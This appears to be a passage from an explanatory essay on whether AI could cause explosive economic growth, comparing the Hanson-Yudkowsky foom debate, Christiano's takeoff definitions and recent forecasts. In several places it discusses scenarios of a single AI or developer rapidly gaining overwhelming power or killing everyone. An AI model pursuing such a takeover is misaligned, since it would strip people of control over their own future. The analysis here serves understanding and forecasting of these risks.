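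His next objection is that feedback in one industry may not add up to feedback in the whole economy. A pizzeria might reinvest its profits to make pizza ever more cheaply, but customers eventually get tired of pizza and want hamburgers, which better pizza ovens don't help to make. Some newer growth models work this way, with new products and firms spreading research more thinly and keeping growth steady. Davidson found that a 2020 model of this type has two odd implications. The number of firms has to grow faster than the population, and a ban on new firms would send output to infinity. He still thought the model made steady growth slightly more likely. The pizza example also seems to apply less to AI that can do any job, because the same systems could design ovens and grills.

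Hammond's last main point is that demand could limit growth. If owners of capital spent all their income on more capital, production would outrun consumption and profits would collapse. Even very rich people have only 24 hours in a day and can use only so many cars. This could limit growth in consumer goods, but people might still want better medicine, space travel or scientific research, and governments might want more weapons. It is unclear whether that demand would support 30 per cent growth.

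### Physical limits, regulation and slow adoption

Output cannot become infinite, because resources are finite. Davidson replies that we can't infer from this how close the limits are. The economy could grow explosively for a while and then slow down as it approached them.

More immediate limits include mining and transporting materials, building power stations and running experiments that take a fixed amount of time. Davidson thought it less than 50 per cent likely that a bottleneck would prevent 30 per cent growth, but said he had spent very little time on the question. He pointed out that China's economy grew by an average of 9.5 per cent a year from 1979 to 2018, that some businesses grow by 30 per cent a year, and that bacteria can double in ten minutes. These comparisons are weak because China could copy technology from richer countries, and a fast-growing business can draw workers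 and materials from the rest of the economy, which the world as a whole can't do.

Erdil and Besiroglu take regulation more seriously than most of the other objections. Governments could limit the training of AI systems or the jobs that firms may give them. But to prevent explosive growth everywhere, they would probably have to cooperate worldwide for a long time, while the gains from dropping the limits grew and the cost of training AI fell. Davidson similarly notes that one country without such limits could be enough for explosive growth. A country that depended on imported chips might not be able to achieve it alone.

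Slow adoption could delay the effects for decades, as it did with electricity. Erdil and Besiroglu found that delays of a few years between investing and having more AI workers reduced growth only slightly. But their test doesn't cover the time firms need to reorganise around a new technology, which caused most of the delay with electricity. AI that could replace a worker without any reorganisation might spread faster than electric motors did.

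The economist William Nordhaus looked for early signs of explosive growth in American data up to 2014, such as a rising share of income going to capital. Five of his seven tests suggested that the economy wasn't heading toward explosive growth, and the other two suggested that such growth might begin around 2100. Davidson took this as evidence against explosive growth before 2040, but not against it later in the century. The data end before the recent advances in AI, so they are weak evidence of its effects.

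### The evidence in late 2026

Davidson's argument requires that AI replace workers, speed up research and raise output, and that the extra output pay for more AI. By December 2026 there was evidence about each step.

Progress is fastest in the range of work AI can do. METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how long they would take a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models have since reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. This trend is a reason to put the chance of sufficiently advanced AI this century well above 30 per cent, the lower bound Davidson gave in 2021. But the tasks are mostly software, and the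 longest have answers that are easy to check, so the trend is weaker evidence about nursing, construction or management.

It is less clear whether AI has begun to accelerate AI research. Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. This looks like the bottleneck in the sandwich example. The company attributed an unusually large improvement in one model to more computing power and organisational investment.

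A month later the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, November 2026). AI may have contributed a lot without speeding up overall progress, or the situation may have changed in a few weeks. The October report is better evidence on speed because it used a measured trend.

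The research loop also needs AI to invent new methods. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. With thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 2 per cent. Two newer models did better but had already been exposed to the method, so their results don't show whether they could have invented it. The test is evidence against full automation of AI research at the time, though it covers only one research problem.

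Investment is already expanding AI capacity rapidly. Davidson and colleagues cite estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, more than tripling each year, and that the computation needed to train a model to a given standard has fallen by about two-thirds a year since 2012. So far, however, the money comes from an economy growing at an ordinary rate, and AI investment can't keep taking a larger share of output forever. For the loop to sustain itself, AI has to generate enough income to pay for its own expansion.

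Growth in world output has not accelerated yet. The IMF's October forecast of 3.1 per cent growth for 2026 is about a tenth of Davidson's threshold. This is consistent with his argument, because growth in his models doesn't accelerate until AI can replace people across much of the economy. Growth figures are a more direct test of the 2026 model, in which automating 8 per cent of tasks in every sector eventually doubles the growth rate. If AI passes that level and growth stays near 3 per cent for many years, the bottlenecks that the model leaves out are probably strong.

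## What past transitions say about the speed of an AI takeoff

If AI makes the world economy grow much faster, the change might take a generation or only a few weeks. Forecasters use the timeline to answer four questions, often all at once: whether another transition will come, when it will come, how fast the economy will grow afterwards, and how abruptly growth will speed up. Answering one doesn't answer the others. For example, the economy could end up doubling every month but take fifty years to reach that rate.

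Hanson has answered all four. In 2008 he put the chance that his series of growth modes would not continue at between a quarter and a half. Since 2000 he has consistently expected the next mode to double the economy within weeks, but he has changed his prediction of when it will start. In 1998 he expected the switch in about 150 years, and ten years later, in IEEE Spectrum, he called it overdue. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* he expected human-level AI to take at least another century, which looks much too long given the progress of the past few years.

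He wrote in 2008 that the transition would take a few years at most. How abrupt the transition will be is the most important question about an AI takeoff, and the one forecasters disagree about most sharply.

### The Hanson-Yudkowsky debate

In late 2008 Hanson argued about this online with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who researched how to make self-improving AI safe. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. "Foom" is slang for an AI improving itself extremely quickly. Both men thought machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and have enormous effects. They disagreed about how likely a single AI was to go suddenly from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1 per cent, and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10 per cent.

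Hanson took an outside view, forecasting from the results of similar past cases, mainly farming and industry, instead of from the details of AI. In *Outside View of Singularity* (2008), he argued that the first people to adopt a new mode of growth had gained less of an advantage each time. Britain started the industrial revolution but did not gain much relative to the rest of Western Europe, because its neighbours could copy its methods and traded with it. He therefore expected AI to change the whole economy within a few years without "a basement AI" taking over the world.

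Hanson also gave the example of a small team that tried to improve its own tools. In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart saw that computers could help people design better computer tools. His team developed the mouse and an early form of hypertext, and showed them to a thousand computer professionals in 1968. But it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up, and it never became radically productive, even at improving its tools. Hanson thought this was because a good tool needs thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

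Yudkowsky thought the comparison missed what was new about AI. Engelbart's tools left their users' brains unchanged, and evolution had likewise produced better animals without much improving how evolution worked. An AI that could rewrite its own code would improve its own ability to make improvements. If it was too weak to do this well, little would happen, but above some threshold each improvement would make the next one easier.

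Eliezer Yudkowsky's closest precedent was the origin of human intelligence. In *Surprised by Brains*, he imagined two observers arguing about early humans before anyone knew what they could do. The sceptic reasons that chimpanzees share 95 per cent of human genes, so they should be 95 per cent as good at trading ideas. But humans built on one another's ideas, and chimpanzees took no part. A small difference in brains led to a huge difference in power, which nothing in the earlier history of animals would have suggested.

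Yudkowsky accepted that past cases are the best guide to some things, such as how long a project will take. But he thought predicting from past cases failed when the causes had changed, because people would only argue about which cases were similar. Moore's law, for example, described the progress of human engineers. If engineers thought a million times faster, chips should improve faster too, however steady the old trend had been. He expected reasoning about causes to give only rough conclusions, such as "things should speed up here", not a doubling time.

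Hanson replied that every comparison ignores some differences, and that a good one keeps the relevant features. Thousands of economists had tested their ideas about growth and innovation on many different cases, whereas Yudkowsky's theory was new and untested. The theory also seemed to conflict with Hanson's figures. If changes to the improver matter most, the first humans should have caused a much larger speed-up than farming or industry did, but in his figures all three speed-ups were of similar size. However, the figures for early humans are the least reliable in his series, which weakens this objection.

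Hanson's best reply was that chimpanzees could not copy what humans had, because useful genes can't easily cross between species, but people can copy each other. That is why inventions spread without their inventors replacing everyone else. Yudkowsky answered that nobody could install an AI's better thinking methods in a human brain. Hanson then asked why other AIs wouldn't get them. A reader of his blog had already suggested that a company can keep its AI's code on its own servers, whereas anyone can see how a neighbour farms. Whether that works depends on security and on competition between AI developers, and we can learn little about either from farming and industry.

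Yudkowsky's strongest point was that Hanson's method predicted an economy doubling every month or so for any breakthrough, whether superintelligence or a series of drugs that each raised IQ by five points. Hanson said he had meant an average over whatever came next, not that growth would be the same in each case. That is a fair defence, but it means the forecast should change once we know the next breakthrough is AI.

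Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky expected the kind of AI that exists in 2026. Hanson thought computer copies of human brains would probably come first, and Yudkowsky thought programmers would write an AI directly. Developers instead trained large neural networks on data, which takes too much computing power for a basement project to keep up.

### Farming and industry compared

Even if farming and industry are the right cases, they differ in how abruptly they arrived. The table uses Hanson's preferred curve, and the length of a transition is the time the new mode took to go from 10 to 90 per cent of its full influence on growth.

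| | Farming | Industry |
|---|---|---|
| Where it began | several regions independently, including the Fertile Crescent | Britain |
| Length of the transition | about 2,400 years | about 430 years |
| Length as a share of the previous doubling time | 1% | 47% |
| Who gained early | farming peoples, who displaced many hunters | Britain, then Western Europe as a whole |
| Visible within a lifetime? | hardly at all | the machines were, but faster growth was not at first |

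We can turn the third row into a forecast by using the world economy's current doubling time of about 23 years. If the next transition took 1 per cent of that time, it would last about three months. If it took 47 per cent, it would last about 11 years, which is close to the "roughly decade duration" that *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes from a later post by Hanson. Hanson thought that a decade would give developers plenty of time to notice problems with their AI systems through ordinary testing. Three months would not be enough, and his own method gives no reason to model the next transition on industry rather than farming.

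Both earlier transitions were slow in absolute terms. Farming took about 4,000 years to spread from the Fertile Crescent to Britain, and two centuries passed between Watt's engine and the start of China's fastest growth. People at the time would also have found the change in growth hard to see. Malthus published his theory of population in 1798, just as it was ceasing to be true of England. At the rate Bouscasse and colleagues estimated for England between 1600 and 1800, productivity rose by only about a tenth in fifty years.

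Hanson's claim that early adopters gained less with industry depends on whom we compare. No factory owner took over the world, and Britain did not conquer France, but by 1900 a few Western European states ruled much of Africa and Asia. The gains from AI will spread if AI companies turn out to be like factories, but a leading company or country could come to dominate others if it is more like Western Europe as a whole.

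One of Hanson's reasons for expecting smaller gains may also stop applying. He noted that each growth mode had fewer human generations per doubling than the one before, which left less time for one family line to outgrow another. At 25 years per generation, hunting had about 9,000 generations per doubling and farming about 36, while industry has less than one. But developers can copy an AI system in minutes, so an AI economy could again have many generations per doubling. Hanson acknowledged that this part of his argument was sensitive to such changes.

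### How little two or three cases can establish

A simple calculation shows how weak the evidence from so few cases is. Suppose we start by treating every possible frequency of an event as equally likely, and then see it happen s times in n cases. By Laplace's rule of succession, the chance that it happens next time is

(s + 1) / (n + 2).

If we count farming and industry as two transitions in which no small group took over, the chance of a takeover in the next one is 1/4. If we add the origin of humans as a case in which one group did take over, the chance rises to 2/5. A chance below 1 per cent would require at least 99 cases without a takeover. Hanson's estimate must therefore depend mostly on other evidence, such as his view, reported by AI Impacts, that innovation usually consists of many small advances. Yudkowsky's estimate can't depend on one well-chosen precedent either. When a commenter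 asked how *Surprised by Brains* was more than a surface analogy, the answer was that it wasn't: "If it proved anything, the debate would have just ended."

Holtz goes further in *All of Brian Holtz's Comments + Replies* and doubts that two transitions form a series. Ege Erdil replied that we also can't assume today's growth rate will last forever, so any long-range forecast needs some model. That is a good reason to build models, but it doesn't make a model with two data points reliable.

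### Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff

Paul Christiano tried to make the disagreement measurable in 2018 by defining slow and fast takeoffs in terms of world output, according to AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020). By his definition, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles, and fast if the one-year doubling comes first.

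Even a "slow" takeoff by this definition would be extraordinary, since doubling in four years takes average growth of about 19 per cent a year, six times the present rate. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* notes that Christiano's gradual scenario is much faster than any mainstream view. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines the terms differently: a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. A five-year takeoff could therefore be slow by Christiano's definition but moderate by Bostrom's.

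Christiano expects a slow takeoff mainly because people can usually build a worse version of a technology before a better one. If a slightly worse AI would be almost as useful, it should already be transforming the economy when the better one arrives. He considers nuclear weapons the biggest exception to this pattern.

He also responds to the comparison with chimpanzees. Evolution never selected chimpanzees for their ability to do science or build a civilisation, so a small change could greatly improve those abilities. AI companies select for usefulness at every stage, so they are unlikely to overlook such a large gain. This argument is strong if developers know which changes will make an AI more useful, but weaker if an important ability depends on something they aren't trying to improve.

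Yudkowsky expects no such build-up in the economic figures. In his main scenario, growth stays ordinary until an AI becomes powerful enough to kill everyone within seconds. They therefore disagree mainly about how much AI systems will achieve before reaching that level, and less about the final speed.

AI Impacts checked whether any past acceleration was fast under a scaled-up version of the definition, in which output doubles in n years without having previously doubled in 4n years. The industrial revolution does not qualify, but early farming apparently does, because output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BCE and had not previously doubled within 4,000 years. Population estimates for that period are especially disputed, so this is poor evidence that a fast takeoff has a precedent.

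### A steady process that looks sudden

Total growth can change abruptly without an abrupt change in technology. In a comment on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Christiano suggests that AI could raise total growth the way he thinks farming did, through a small part of the economy that grows faster than the rest.

Suppose that a fully automated sector makes up 1 per cent of the economy and doubles every year, while everything else grows by 3 per cent. Total growth in any year is

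3% + 97% × (the automated sector's share at the start of the year).

If the economy starts at a size of 100, the next ten years look like this:

| Year | Automated sector | Everything else | Total | Growth during the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99 | 100 | |
| 1 | 2 | 102 | 104 | 4.0% |
| 2 | 4 | 105 | 109 | 4.9% |
| 3 | 8 | 108 | 116 | 6.6% |
| 4 | 16 | 111 | 127 | 9.7% |
| 5 | 32 | 115 | 147 | 15.2% |
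| 6 | 64 | 118 | 182 | 24.1% |
| 7 | 128 | 122 | 250 | 37.1% |
| 8 | 256 | 125 | 381 | 52.7% |
| 9 | 512 | 129 | 641 | 68.1% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 133 | 1,157 | 80.5% |

For the first two years, an economist looking only at the total might take the extra growth for a good spell. In year 7, total growth passes 30 per cent, Davidson's threshold for explosive growth, though the automated sector changed in the same way that year as in every other. Ten years before the table begins, the sector would have been about 0.001 per cent of the economy, too small to show up in the figures.

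This takeoff is slow by Christiano's definition. The first four-year doubling of output is complete in year 7, and output never doubles within a single year, because its annual growth rate approaches 100 per cent without reaching it. If the automated sector quadrupled every year instead, output would grow by 79 per cent in the four years up to year 3 and then by 113 per cent in year 4 alone, which would be a fast takeoff.

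The dividing line between a slow and a fast takeoff is where AI output roughly triples each year. Christiano explains why in the comments on *A slow takeoff might still look fast*. Suppose AI output adds to human output and triples every year. Total output first doubles in a year when AI output goes from 100 to 300 per cent of human output, raising the total from 2 to 4 times the human level. In the four years before that, AI output grew from almost nothing to 100 per cent of human output, so the total roughly doubled. If human output also grows by 3 per cent a year, AI output can slightly more than triple each year and the takeoff will still be slow.

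Christiano thought that AI output was already growing faster than threefold, and raised his estimate of the chance of a fast takeoff from 30 per cent to between 40 and 50 per cent. Most of the increase was for takeoffs that would only just count as fast, and he put the chance of a much more sudden takeoff below 10 per cent. He still expected people and AI to complement each other's work, which would slow the takeoff, but one person in the discussion thought this effect would be small enough to ignore.

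The revenue of AI companies gives some idea of how realistic the example is. According to *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, Anthropic's revenue tripled in one quarter of 2026, a pace that would multiply it about 80-fold in a year. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (November 2026) reports that growth then slowed to about 47 per cent a quarter, which would still multiply revenue almost fivefold in a year. At $17 billion a quarter, the company's sales were well under 0.1 per cent of world output.

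These figures fit the early rows of such a table, but they don't show that the later rows will follow. The example assumes that the automated sector maintains its growth rate as it gets larger, and that its products keep their value. Computing has maintained its growth rate for decades, but its products haven't kept their value.

Hanson's *IEEE Spectrum* article describes another way steady progress could have a sudden effect. He pictures the jobs people do as a landscape and the abilities of machines as a rising sea. If many jobs need about the same level of ability, they form a plateau, and a small rise in the sea floods them all at once. This picture fits copies of human brains well, since they would be about as good as people at almost everything. The AI systems of 2026 are much better at some kinds of work than others, so machines are more likely to take over jobs in stages.

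### Whether newer forecasts need the historical record

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), the book that made these questions widely known, begins with Hanson's growth modes and his two-week doubling time. But Bostrom then writes that his case does not depend on extrapolating past growth. His own argument about takeoff uses a different equation:

rate of improvement in intelligence = design effort / difficulty of improvement.

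Once an AI does most of its own design work, design effort rises with its intelligence. If the difficulty of improving the AI stays the same, its intelligence grows exponentially. If the difficulty falls, growth is faster than exponential, and if the difficulty rises in proportion to intelligence, intelligence grows by the same amount each year. Bostrom thought a takeoff lasting decades was unlikely. We can't test that view against the history of farming and industry, because that history contains no measurement of how hard AI is to improve.

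Later work has tried to supply such measurements. Scott Alexander's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* (2023) describes a model by Tom Davidson that starts from the computing power needed to train AI. The model predicts about three years between AI that can do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do them all, with far more capable systems within another year. Alexander compares this to skiing down Mount Everest, because the change would be continuous but still fast.

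In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Tom Houlden (2025) considered what would happen if AI took over AI research while the supply of chips stayed fixed. They gave about a 60 per cent chance that more than three years of progress would fit into one, and about a 20 per cent chance that more than ten years would. Their estimates depend on how much automation speeds up research at first, how quickly further gains become harder, and how far software is from its limits. Like their paper, the 2026 model by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues uses modern data on research and automation.

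Factories and robots would take longer. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Davidson and Rose Hadshar estimate that fully automated factories using present-day physical technology could copy themselves about once a year. That is the growth rate of the automated sector in the table above. They think very small machines might eventually copy themselves in days or weeks, partly because some living things reproduce that quickly. Neither estimate relies on past economic growth modes.

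*Foom & Doom 1* (2025) makes a case closer to Yudkowsky's. It predicts that a much more powerful kind of AI than today's language models will arrive, probably within 5 to 25 years, built on a fairly simple method that nobody has discovered. If very little research separates the first unimpressive version from superintelligence, no weaker version will have time to spread through the economy. The takeoff would then be sudden and confined to one place, even if the AI never improved itself. This contradicts Christiano's premise that a slightly worse version will come first and be widely used.

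So rejecting Hanson's comparison with farming and industry would leave nearly all the recent estimates unchanged. But they have a similar weakness. The models use little more than a decade of data on how quickly AI software improves, from a time when people did most of the research, to predict progress when AI would do it. Yudkowsky's objection to extending Moore's law past the arrival of faster engineers applies here too, and the change in who does the research could make progress either faster or slower than the models predict.
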